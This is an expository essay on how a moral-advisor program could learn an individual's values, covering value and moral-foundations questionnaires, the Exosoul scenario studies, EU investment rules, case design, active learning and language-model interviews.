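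People like Anna and Ben are not unusual. Kahane and colleagues found almost no connection between the two parts of utilitarianism in ordinary people. The correlation, which is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly, was 0.04 in a sample of 960 people and 0.14 in a sample of 282. Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy it was 0.75. Philosophers who accept one part tend to accept the other, presumably because they know the theory requires both.

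The same contrast appears when people describe their own position. The 282 ordinary people rated their agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism, and these ratings correlated at only 0.35 with their scores on the scale. The philosophers rated how utilitarian they were, and those ratings correlated at 0.76 with their scores. The designers of a ready-made utilitarian advisor could therefore rely on a philosopher's request for it, but someone else who finds the description appealing may refuse to follow its advice. Only 4 or 5 per cent of the ordinary people averaged 5 or more on the scale. A program could ask anyone who selects the utilitarian version to rate the nine statements, and point out the ones they reject before advising them.

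### Recognising yourself in a portrait

The Oxford scale measures how close a person's views are to one theory. Other questionnaires cover a wider range of values and do not require the user to lean towards any theory. The best known come from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who distinguished ten basic values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature.

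The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this assumes people have consciously articulated their values and can report them accurately. His Portrait Values Questionnaire assumes less, because it describes people who hold particular values and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. Someone who couldn't list her values may still recognise herself in a description, which makes this method promising for the users without a moral theory who concerned Giubilini and Savulescu.

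The short version has 21 portraits and takes most people two to five minutes. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, has included it since 2002. One portrait describes someone who thinks "people should follow rules at all times, even when no-one is watching". Answers run from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all".

GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, sets out the scoring. The scorer first reverses the answers by subtracting each from 7, so that a high number means an important value, and then averages the portraits that belong to the same value. Universalism has three portraits and every other value has two. Take the pharmacist whose regular customer has run out of heart medicine. The relevant values are conformity, which covers obeying rules and not upsetting others, and benevolence, which covers caring for the people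 one is close to. These are her invented answers:

| Portrait | Value | Her answer | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks people should always follow rules | Conformity | 2 | 5 |
| Always wants to behave properly | Conformity | 2 | 5 |
| Wants to help the people around her | Benevolence | 1 | 6 |
| Is loyal to her friends | Benevolence | 2 | 5 |

She scores 5 for conformity and 5.5 for benevolence. These high scores may reflect a tendency to answer "like me" to nearly everything rather than strong commitments, so the scorer subtracts her average over all 21 portraits from each score. If her reversed answers add up to 105, her average is 5, and her corrected scores are 0 for conformity and 0.5 for benevolence. In the 2012 survey of 29 countries, the average corrected score for benevolence was 0.64, so helping people matters slightly less to her, relative to her other values, than it does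 to the average respondent.

A colleague who gives lower ratings overall scores 4 for conformity and 4.5 for benevolence. His 21 answers add up to 77, an average of 3.67, and subtracting that average gives corrected scores of 0.33 and 0.83. He rated the portraits about rules lower than she did, but they rate higher relative to his other answers than they do relative to hers. GESIS recommends the correction for comparisons of this kind, because attitudes and behaviour depend on how important a value is relative to opposing ones.

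The correction is much less useful to an advisor that serves only one person. It subtracts the same number from all of the pharmacist's scores, so benevolence stays half a point ahead of conformity. If she had given every portrait the top rating, all ten corrected scores would be 0, and the program would correctly record that she had expressed no priorities. It would then need to ask her to choose between values, as the Schwartz Value Survey partly does by having people pick their most and least important values before they rate the others.

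Many people come close to endorsing everything. In the 2012 survey, 19 of the 21 portraits averaged above the midpoint of the scale. The exceptions were the person who wants to be rich and the one who looks for adventure and risk. Loyalty to friends averaged 5.09 out of 6. Schwartz found the same tendency when he tested his questionnaires, and he gave his response scales more points on the favourable side to allow finer distinctions there.

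The pharmacist's half-point lead for benevolence is also fragile. If she had answered 2 instead of 1 to the portrait of someone who helps others, the two values would have tied. Each value has only two portraits, so small changes can alter the order. People's answers to the portraits for one value often don't agree closely either, partly because Schwartz chose the portraits to cover different sides of it. He later produced a version with 57 portraits and 19 narrower values, which separates obeying rules from not upsetting people. That distinction would be useful here, since supplying the medicine breaks a rule and refusing it upsets a customer.

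Even perfectly reliable scores would not be enough to work out what the pharmacist should do. Schwartz deliberately leaves situations out of his questionnaires because he thinks of basic values as holding across them, though he notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about a specific setting, such as work. The pharmacist might be strict about rules at work and relaxed about them at home, so an advisor for her working life should ask about work. But a rating of helpfulness would still not show how ill a customer has to be before she would break the law for him.

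### Rating moral statements

The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire is more directly about morality. It comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, and that cultures and individuals give these different importance. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, developed the new version with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.)

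The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) has 36 statements, six for each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. People rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for each concern is the average of its six ratings. The earlier version had a single score for fairness, which Atari and colleagues divided into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning that people get what their effort or merit deserves. They point out that someone can care about both.

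Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality helps an advisor, because people who all value fairness can disagree about how to share a prize. But averaging the answers on each scale can still hide the most relevant one. Suppose three friends win €3,000 for a design, and one of them did most of the work. The user gives a 5 to the equality statement that people who work together should "share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder on it". She gives a 2 to each of the other five statements on that scale, which are mostly about incomes and wealth in society. Her equality score is 15 divided by 6, or 2.5. If she scores 4 for proportionality, a program that uses only the scores will advise her to divide the money by effort, even though her answer to the one statement about a situation like hers supports giving each friend €1,000.

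A program can reduce this problem by keeping the individual answers and looking for the statement closest to the user's situation. Psychologists average the answers to get a stable measure of a general concern, but a program that gives advice doesn't need to discard the detail.

### What the scores predict

Scores from these questionnaires predict some things well. Atari and colleagues used their six scores to predict 30 scores from other scales, which measured such things as empathy, religiosity and political orientation. On average, the six scores explained 37 per cent of the differences between people, compared with 30 per cent for the old version of the questionnaire. But most of those scales also ask people to rate general statements, so the result is better evidence about attitudes than about decisions. Atari and colleagues also cite research linking the old version to voting and charitable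 giving.

The Oxford scale is more closely related to people's judgments of cases. Kahane and colleagues gave the 282 people three dilemmas about personal sacrifice and impartiality, such as whether a person may favour their own country when giving to charity. Impartial beneficence scores correlated at 0.50 with the answers, so they explain 25 per cent of the differences in those answers (the square of the correlation). Instrumental harm scores correlated at 0.32 with willingness to accept killing one person to save several, which is about 10 per cent, and had almost no connection with answers to the three dilemmas. A score therefore helps predict judgments of cases that resemble its own statements much more than judgments of other cases.

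Conduct is harder to predict from value scores. In the European Social Survey, no corrected value score had a correlation stronger than 0.08 with how often people did voluntary or charitable work. The correlation for benevolence was 0.06, which explains less than half of one per cent of the differences in how often people volunteered. Volunteering also depends on free time and on being asked, so a person can sincerely value helping others and never volunteer. Even so, a program's predictions of volunteering from the benevolence score alone would be close to guesses.

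### The first Exosoul questionnaire

Exosoul, a project based at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, tried to build software on scores like these but gave up the attempt. The project aims to build a "software exoskeleton", a program that stands between a person and the digital world and acts on that person's moral preferences, for example when a website asks for personal data. The team planned to give each new user a default profile from a questionnaire and refine that profile as the person used the software.

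In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) tested the first step on 330 young people recruited at the university, and kept 317 after removing those with extreme scores. The average age was 20.5. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and measured two ethical positions (idealism, a concern never to harm others, and relativism, the view that what is right depends on the situation), four personality traits (honesty with humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and normativism, an outlook that values external norms such as law and order.

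The researchers then used cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar scores. It suggested two groups, which they named "virtuous" (210 people) and "opportunist" (107 people). The virtuous group scored higher on idealism, honesty and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. A statistical check assigned 98.7 per cent of people to the correct group. Because the groups were created from the scores, this shows only that the two groups were easy to tell apart on those scores.

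The harder test was whether the groups behaved differently. The participants had also reported how often they violated other people's privacy (by using a friend's photo without permission, for instance), infringed copyright, and took precautions such as reading privacy policies. The opportunists reported more violations of both kinds and fewer precautions. These differences were statistically significant but small. The published figures imply that group membership explained about 8 per cent of the variation in privacy violations, 9 per cent in copyright infringement and 2 per cent in precautions. If the reports in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen opportunist would report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous person about two times in three, compared with one time in two if the groups did not differ.

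Alfieri and colleagues divided the same people into four groups, "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist", to match four moral outlooks from an existing theory. This hardly helped, as the groups explained about 7, 8 and 4 per cent of the differences in the same behaviours. On privacy violations, only the opportunists stood out, so an advisor would have had no reason to treat the other three groups differently from one another.

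A year later the project changed its method. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, gave the questionnaire's poor predictive power as the main reason. They concluded that a label such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what a person would do in specific circumstances. They also objected that the labels were judgmental, when the software was supposed to respect users' preferences whatever they were. The new questionnaire asked people what they would do in everyday situations.

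Conduct was a reasonable test for Exosoul, which is meant to act as its user would, but it is a less fair test of a moral advisor. A student who values honesty and still uses unlicensed software may be falling short of her own standards, and she is the kind of person Giubilini and Savulescu want to help. The 2022 results therefore do not show that the scores misdescribed what the students thought right. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare the scores with the students' verdicts on cases. But the results do show how little we can learn about an individual from two or four types, and a moral advisor that sorted its users into types would face the same problem.

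The team also considered and rejected the standard questionnaires about values and morality. These included the moral foundations questionnaires and a similar one that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. The team objected that such questionnaires tie morality to social life, although people can judge themselves right or wrong when nobody else is involved. It also objected that they divide morality into areas such as family, group and property, so an answer about one area may not carry over to others.

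Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* that many of Schwartz's values are not purely descriptive, because the words for them already recommend a way of acting. People tend to assume that benevolence is good and its absence bad, so a question about benevolence invites approval. Donati and colleagues also argue that Schwartz's theory fails to separate the values a person adopts from the actions that person takes to live up to them.

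The high average ratings in the European survey fit the first part of this criticism, though they would also be high if most people really do care about their friends. The portraits avoid only some of the difficulty. They never use the word "benevolence", and respondents judge how similar they are to the person described instead of whether they approve of her. But a person who wants to help those around her is more attractive than one who wants to be rich, and most respondents would like to resemble her. The criticism applies even more strongly to a menu that offers "justice" or "honesty" by name. An advisor can make the choice harder by giving the attractive answer a drawback, for instance by asking whether the user would tell a friend an unwelcome truth that might end the friendship.

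### Asking investors about sustainability

Financial advice in the European Union is a large practical example of a menu of moral criteria. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2021/1253, which took effect in August 2022, firms that give investment advice or manage clients' portfolios, whether through human advisers or automated services, had to ask clients about their "sustainability preferences". Firms were to establish the client's other objectives and circumstances first, so that a wish for green investments would not displace questions about risk or when the client would need the money.

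A client who wanted sustainability to count could choose one or more of three options:

- A minimum share of the investment goes into activities that meet the EU's official list of environmental criteria, known as the taxonomy.
- A minimum share goes into "sustainable investments" under a broader legal definition, which includes social goals.
- The investment takes account of its main harmful effects on matters such as the climate or workers' rights, and the client decides which effects matter.

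The answers limited what the adviser could recommend. A firm could not present a product as meeting the client's preferences if it did not. If no available product met those preferences, the client could change them, and the firm had to record that decision and the reasons for it. The adviser could recommend any otherwise suitable product to clients who expressed no preference.

Unlike a simple menu, this procedure asks the client to state a quantity that has consequences, but few people have ever thought about what that number should be. Suppose a client says that at least 20 per cent of her money should meet the taxonomy's criteria, and the firm's three suitable funds reach 3, 6 and 11 per cent. She lowers her minimum to 10 and buys the third fund. The firm now records her minimum as 10 per cent, although her concern for the environment has not changed. She may have guessed 20 without knowing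 what was usual, and she chose 10 after learning what the firm had to sell. If the firm reuses the 10 per cent next year, when better funds may be available, it will treat the limits of this year's products as her principle. The firm should also record her original 20 per cent and why she gave it up.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new rules that would sort sustainable financial products into three categories: those that invest sustainably, those that support a transition to sustainability, and those that take sustainability into account in more basic ways. Most clients would find it easier to choose between named categories than to set a percentage under a legal definition. But this would also move more of the moral judgment from the client to whoever decides what each category may contain. A client who objects to weapons but not to gas would still need to be asked about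 weapons.

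## Asking people to judge cases

Someone who cannot state her principles can still say whether she would hand in a wallet with €1,000 in it that she found on a walk. A scenario questionnaire relies on this ability by describing situations and asking people what they would do or what they judge right. Such situations are easier to think about than ethical preferences themselves, which Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation*, describe as hard to elicit because they are latent and abstract.

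Cases also make values compete. A man whose friend shows him a hopeless business plan has to give up some honesty or some kindness.

The drawback, as with the three lies, is that the program has to infer the principle. The woman who hands in the wallet may be thinking of its owner, of the law, or of how she would feel spending the money. Asking her why is one way to narrow this down.

### Thirteen everyday scenarios

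The Exosoul team did this in the questionnaire that replaced its personality scores. Alfieri and colleagues wrote thirteen scenarios, each with a setting, a problem and a possible action. In one, the user is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbers on cards by hand. The user says whether she would stop and help, yes or no. She then rates, from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much), how much each of four reasons weighed on her choice:

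- the consequences for others
- the consequences for herself
- her personal experiences
- respect for the law

The list combines two distinctions from moral philosophy, one between oneself and others and one between consequences and rules. "Personal experiences" stands for the rules a person has worked out for herself, and "the law" stands for the rules society sets.

The ratings can distinguish people who give the same answer for different reasons. In another scenario, ripe fruit hangs on the trees of a private park with an open gate and nobody around. One person leaves the fruit because taking it is illegal, and another because it belongs to someone who may want it. Donati and colleagues suggest a variation in which some of the fruit has fallen and is rotting on the ground. The second person might now take a piece, since nobody seems to be harvesting it, but the first still has the same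 reason not to. A program that stored only the two refusals would miss this difference. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment about how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash, infers people's preferences from their choices without collecting their reasons.

### Checking the pilot's claims against its figures

Alfieri and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 122 people, of whom 88 finished it. It took 26 minutes on average, or two minutes per scenario. Those who finished may be more patient than the typical app user.

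The team wrote some scenarios to bring out one particular reason, and reported that these worked as expected. It gave two examples. In the first, the user learns of a lie that affects the good name of someone she knows, and has to decide whether to tell her. The second is the fruit scenario. These are the average ratings from the people who answered "no":

| Answer | People | Others | Self | Experience | Law |
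|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not tell her about the lie | 14 | 3.86 | 4.36 | 4.43 | 1.71 |
| Would not take the fruit | 76 | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.01 | 4.04 |

Alfieri and colleagues conclude that the 14 people who would keep quiet would do so mainly because of the consequences for themselves. They point to the high average rating of 4.36, the lack of any rating below 3 and the small spread. But personal experience has a higher average, the same minimum and almost the same spread. The averages imply totals of 61 for consequences for oneself and 62 for personal experience, a difference of one point on one person's form. The figures do show that the law hardly mattered to these people. In the fruit scenario, the law comes first by about two points in total across 76 people, and the team admits that this result is less clear.

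People rated experience highly in almost every case. It averaged 4.23 among the 83 people who would not secretly raise their exam grades and 4.11 among the 70 who would urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing. It averaged 4.70 among the ten who would give money to Wikipedia, although the team had written that scenario to bring out consequences for oneself. Among the 74 who would reveal the lie, the average was 4.20 in the paper's table but 4.30 in its text. With either figure, people rated experience about as highly when they would speak up as when they would keep quiet, so the rating does little to explain which they chose.

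Alfieri and colleagues acknowledge that this reason is "not very informative" and plan to split it into two: the satisfaction a choice gives, and the image of oneself it presents to others. The problem is probably the wording, since almost any choice draws on experience. The team itself has interpreted the reason in several ways, and the people filling in the form had even less information about what it meant. In 2023 the team took it to mean personal principles. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, treated it as a measure of expertise. Two years later, Donati and colleagues interpreted a 5 from someone who would help the clerk as a likely sign that she expected some gratification from helping.

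A better test of a reason compares people who chose differently. To show that people keep quiet about the lie because they fear for themselves, the team would need to know how the 74 who would speak up rated that reason. If their ratings also averaged 4.3, fear would not explain why the others would keep quiet.

The ratings also don't record whether a reason counted for or against the action. A user who keeps quiet about the lie may give "consequences for others" a 5 because the news would hurt her friend, and a user who speaks up may give it a 5 because her friend's reputation is at stake. The 2024 paper treats someone who takes the fruit and gives the law a high rating as inconsistent, and derives nothing from the answer. The formal model that the team later built on the scenarios also discards answers whose reasons do not fit. But this person may have cared about the law and decided that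 other reasons mattered more when only one piece of fruit was involved, which is how Ross describes an overridden duty. Asking which way each reason counted would remove the ambiguity.

Finally, most people gave the same answers. In the five scenarios for which Alfieri and colleagues give counts, between 80 and 94 per cent of people agreed. A program that assumed, without asking, that a user would leave her exam grades alone would be right for 83 of the 88 people. That answer still belongs in her profile, but the program could fill it in by default and use the two minutes to ask her about a case on which people disagree.

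### Writing the cases

In the Exosoul scenarios, users say what they would do, so an advisor that relied on the same scenarios could mistake a user's lapses for his standards. A man who dreads arguments, for example, may say that he would not mention the showers to his roommate, but wish he were braver. Asking users separately what they would do and what they should do takes one more answer per case, and would show where they fall short of their own standards and could use advice.

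The question "Should you?" needs more than two possible answers. Of the 88 people in the pilot, 78 would not give to Wikipedia. Some of them may believe they ought to give but never do, while others may think giving is generous but optional. Both groups could agree that giving is the right thing to do. A program can distinguish them by letting people judge not giving as wrong, acceptable, or better than giving.

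A strict choice between yes and no can also force people to invent facts. A user may want to know whether her friend already knows about the lie before deciding whether to tell her. If the program offers "it depends" as an answer, it should ask what the answer depends on, because otherwise the user can choose it to avoid every hard case. Her reply may be a criterion she had not thought to mention, and the program can use it to write the next case.

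A user may also have all the facts and still be unable to choose. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe their kidney transplant research, which let people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. This option helps show which differences between patients people consider significant. But a user may flip the coin because the patients seem equal to her, or because each has a strong claim and she is torn. The program can find out which by slightly improving one patient's prospects, say by an extra month of life. If the patients seemed equal, she should now prefer that patient, but if she was torn, the extra month probably won't settle it.

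The designer also has to choose between everyday cases and extreme ones, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Extreme cases can isolate a single principle, as Cushman and colleagues' matched pairs did, but few users will ever ask for advice about a trolley. Donati and colleagues have more ordinary decisions in mind, such as whether to switch off an ad blocker on an independent newspaper's website, turn down the thermostat, or give up an earlier appointment to a man in a wheelchair.

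Local customs affect how people judge everyday cases. Donati and colleagues note that many communities accept taking a little fruit, so a "yes" may reflect where someone grew up more than how much she respects the law in general. Everyday cases can also be too easy, as the lopsided answers in the pilot suggest. A designer can keep the everyday setting and change one detail at a time. If a user would hand in a wallet containing €1,000, the next questions can lower the amount to €200 and then €20. The amount at which her answer changes is more informative than another "yes" to a new story.

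The wording of a case can suggest the expected answer. In the original fruit scenario, the user decides whether to go in and "steal some". "Steal" implies that the act is wrong and reminds people of the law, although the scenario was supposed to test how much the law matters. Donati and colleagues later listed "steal" and "messy line" among the questionnaire's biased expressions and changed "steal some" to "grab one". They call the change innocuous because they collected no new answers. In a new survey the change would matter, and its effect would be hard to interpret because it reduces the amount of fruit as well as softening the verb. To measure the effect of the verb, a designer could ask half of a test group about stealing one piece and the other half about taking one.

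Short cases leave out details that readers fill in for themselves. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) discusses the criticism that moral dilemmas lose their context and local setting when researchers put them to a crowd online. It adds that people's answers cannot reflect their true judgments if the researchers represent the options badly. One reader of the lie scenario may picture her sister, while another pictures a colleague she barely knows. The program can ask each reader whom she pictured and store this with her verdict, so that it does not apply a verdict about her sister to everyone in the office.

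The extra questions take time, and the pilot had already lost people at 26 minutes. Without the ratings of reasons, it would have needed 13 answers instead of 65. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a questionnaire that has no such ratings. It asks about ten yes-or-no cases, such as whether to scan a QR code for a café discount, but its purpose was to check predictions about people the researchers had already studied through a game. A designer who also wants reasons has to ask about fewer parts of a person's life. An advisor could learn a good deal about how the pharmacist judges at work from thirteen cases about dispensing medicine, but if the cases were spread over her whole life, there would be only one or two for each part.

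### Asking what matters before posing the cases

People who fill in the Exosoul questionnaire have no say in its thirteen situations or four reasons. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on eliciting people's preferences for use in AI systems. They question whether collecting structured answers justifies claiming that people took part in the design, and they set out ten dimensions for judging participation. Donati and colleagues say that experiments with their questionnaire should follow the review's recommendations.

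Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give people a larger part. They start by asking people which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then edit the answers by merging features that people described in different words, clarifying vague ones, and adding features that moral theories treat as relevant but nobody mentioned. New participants check the edited list and can add or remove items. In early results, almost everyone wanted urgency and time on the waiting list to count, and the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants.

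The researchers write cases only after the features have been listed, choosing patients so that those features conflict. For example, one patient might have waited longer while the other has more years to gain. The researchers use this order because people seem better at identifying which features matter than at reporting how much weight each should get. Savulescu and Maslen's form requires people to report the weights, which they find harder.

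The list of features also means the system needs less data. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider letting a machine find its own patterns in the text of moral problems instead, and suggest that this might take 1,000 people who each describe 100 problems and judge 100 more, which is more than any single user could supply. A model built on features that people recognise can also give reasons they understand.

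The procedure was designed for surveys of many people, but a program could adapt it to one person. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney allocation that began this way. The interviewer asked each person which features mattered, then built the first comparison from two of those features.

The woman deciding whether to report a colleague for padding his expense claims tells the program that the amount and whether anyone has warned him should matter, and that friendship should not. The program then describes a man who has taken €300 after a warning and another who has taken €2,000 without one, and she says which of them she ought to report if she could report only one. It also describes the €2,000 case twice, once with a close friend and once with a near stranger. If she thinks she should report only the stranger, she may be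 showing a favouritism that she would disown, or she may believe in a duty of loyalty that she forgot to list. Her verdicts don't show which explanation is right, but the program can show her both verdicts and ask her.

Features that usually occur together need cases that separate them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether people who favour younger patients care about age itself or about the years a patient has left. To find out, they would vary life expectancy while keeping age the same. Similarly, a colleague who has padded expenses by a large sum has usually done so for a long time, so the program needs a case in which the colleague took €2,000 in one afternoon.

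The procedure can still miss principles that people use without being able to name them, such as the one about intended harm in Cushman and colleagues' study. A person who judges by that principle may not list intention, and the program would then write no cases about it. Adding features from moral theories helps, but it brings back the problem of a menu that suggests answers. To avoid this, the program can leave an added feature off the list it shows her and include a pair of cases that differ only in that feature.

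The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of features. If each of *n* features favours one patient or the other, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 different conflicts: 3 for three features, 15 for five and 511 for ten. At the Exosoul pilot's pace of two minutes per case, judging all 511 would take 17 hours, even without varying the size of each difference. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore suggest studying a few features at a time and asking only about the conflicts that provide the most information.

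### Choosing the next case from earlier answers

A program can save time by using the user's earlier answers to choose the most informative conflicts. Computer scientists call this active learning. For example, the answer the pharmacist gave earlier about the heart medicine shows only whether her weight for legality is above the tipping point of 0.7 (if she refuses) or below it (if she supplies the medicine). The program can write cases with other tipping points by changing how ill the customer is in the case.

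Suppose her true weight is 0.6. The program starts with a case that tips at 0.5, and she refuses. It then tries 0.75 and 0.625, and she supplies the medicine both times. At 0.5625 she refuses. These four answers place her weight between 0.5625 and 0.625. With randomly chosen tipping points, the program would need about 30 answers on average to reach the same precision.

But if she is unsure about the first case and says she would supply the medicine, the program places her weight below 0.5 and asks about 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. She refuses every time, so it estimates her weight at just under 0.5 and never tests a higher one. A run of identical answers that pushes the estimate up against the limit set by an earlier answer is a warning sign. A well-designed program would then repeat the first case.

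In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined such failures with simulated people. Each simulated person chose between two cases in up to 50 questions, usually by adding up weighted features. The study compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One asks about the pair for which its current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, assigns probabilities to many possible models and picks the question whose answer should narrow them down most. The researchers tested each approach by how well the resulting model predicted that person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

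Both adaptive methods beat random questions when the simulated people's weights stayed the same. The researchers then changed the weights partway through, to imitate someone who works out her view while answering. With five features, the Bayesian method usually beat random questions again within 10 to 20 more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had selected their earlier questions to estimate weights that the person no longer held.

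Inconsistent answers mattered less when the weights were stable. If a simulated person made mistakes only when two options were close, the Bayesian method still did better than random questions, in one condition after as few as 20 comparisons. If the weights varied from one question to the next, adaptive questions had almost no advantage. Real people's answers also vary. In a kidney allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants judged some comparisons repeatedly over ten days, and for certain comparisons 10 to 18 per cent of the answers differed from the person's usual choice. Answers seemed to vary more on difficult comparisons, which adaptive methods tend to select.

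The adaptive methods also lost most of their advantage when the program was built on the wrong model of how a person judges. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, while the program modeled them as adding up weights. Adaptive questions then did no better than random ones, or did worse, when there were few features, and were slightly better after 30 questions when there were many. Accuracy also fell as more features were missing from the program's list, as intention would be if a user never mentioned it.

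These results come from invented people with randomly drawn weights, so they show how the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail with real users. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more influence if the designer expects people's views to settle as they answer more questions. The order of the questions can also change people's verdicts. An adaptive program gives each user a different order, so two people with the same principles could end up with different profiles because they answered the first question differently.

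A fixed set of cases is safer for a first version of an advisor, since the designer can test the wording and order in advance. A program that adapts its questions can include some random ones as a check. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged which COVID-19 patients should have priority. Each participant answered both questions the program chose and random ones, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same person. If an advisor's profile of the pharmacist fits her answers to the cases it chose but keeps mispredicting her answers to the random ones, the advisor should go back to her early answers before asking anything more difficult.

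## Letting a language model hold the interview

A fixed form collects only the answers its designer planned for. When a language model leads the interview, the user replies in her own words, and the program uses those words to decide what to ask next. The loop runs like this:

1. The program describes a case or asks a question.
2. The user answers freely.
3. The program works out which principles would explain the answer.
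4. It asks a question on which those principles disagree.
5. When one principle is left, or the user has had enough, it writes a summary.
6. The user corrects the summary, and the program stores the corrected version with the answers behind it.

For example, a manager is writing a reference for a former employee who used to drink. The program asks whether he would mention the drinking. He says no, because "that's his private life, and he's been sober for a year". He may believe that references should leave out private matters, or that people shouldn't still be penalized for a problem they have overcome. To find out which, the program asks what he would do if the man still drank but it had never affected his work. If privacy were the reason, the manager would still leave it out, but he says he would feel obliged to mention it. The program then writes the rule "I leave a past problem out of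 a reference if the person has overcome it." The manager adds "unless they ask me directly, because I won't lie".

A yes-or-no form would have recorded only the first "no". The follow-up worked because it changed only one thing. If the program had asked about a man who still drinks and wants to drive a school bus, the manager would probably have mentioned the drinking whichever of the two principles they held, since the danger to children could outweigh privacy. A language model writes its questions on the spot, so the designer can't test them in advance.

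### How well interviews predict judgments

Researchers can test an interview by asking people to judge new cases and checking whether a model that has read the transcript predicts their answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asking 121 people when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread. Thirty people wrote a paragraph about their views. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed the others for five minutes, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or questions about specific situations. GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to approve of the theft in new situations.

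All three kinds of interview improved on the estimates GPT-4 made without knowing anything about the person. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the paragraphs people wrote, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could have been chance. So this is weak evidence for interviewing people about morality instead of letting them write down their views. However, the writers overrated their paragraphs, scoring them 5.4 out of 7 for how well they covered the subject, but 4.8 after seeing the test cases.

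Free answers can include distinctions that a bare "yes" would leave out. In one transcript, GPT-4 asked a participant about taking bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that but objected to stealing the bread to get back at the company, a motive the question had not mentioned.

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each question cover something the earlier ones had not. This gives a broad picture in five minutes, but it discourages follow-ups like the one about the man who still drinks. The instructions for an advisor's interviewer need to allow several questions on one subject, until the answers show which of the rival principles the person holds.

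Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built an interview that stays on one subject and encourages people to reflect on it, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They wanted to give each person a "reward model", a program that scores an AI system's behaviour by that person's standards. The user sees a few varied examples of behaviour and explains what is right or wrong with each. The language model then suggests features she may be relying on and others she might consider. She responds, and can go back to the examples if she has changed her mind.

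In the second stage, the program chooses the example with the most uncertain verdict for its next question. Uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities the program assigns to the two possible verdicts. An example rated 55 per cent likely to be "respectful" and 45 per cent likely to be "disrespectful" has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one rated 95 to 5 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the program chooses the first.

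In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples among other people's orchards was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas taken from the Moral Machine. Blair and colleagues compared their system with one that saw the same kinds of examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained only on verdicts. These are the percentages of new verdicts each method predicted correctly (for the orchards, averaged over the two possible verdicts, so that guessing scores 50):

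| Method | Orchards | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with reflection | 68 | 65 |
| Explanations without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own verdicts | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on 30 verdicts from every participant | 48 | 77 |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second result is uncertain because it comes from only nine people. But for the car, a simple network did much better than the interview and took less of the person's time. The car interviews averaged 18 minutes. People judged 50 dilemmas in 12 minutes, so 30 verdicts would have taken about seven minutes.

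In the car study, the dilemmas varied in a known list of features, such as the number and age of the people at risk, which the network received as numbers. Nobody had such a list for respect. Participants in that study used 12 different features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set. An interview is most useful when the features that matter to the user aren't yet known. Once they are, short verdicts on well-chosen cases may provide more information per minute. The interviewer was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model might narrow the gap.

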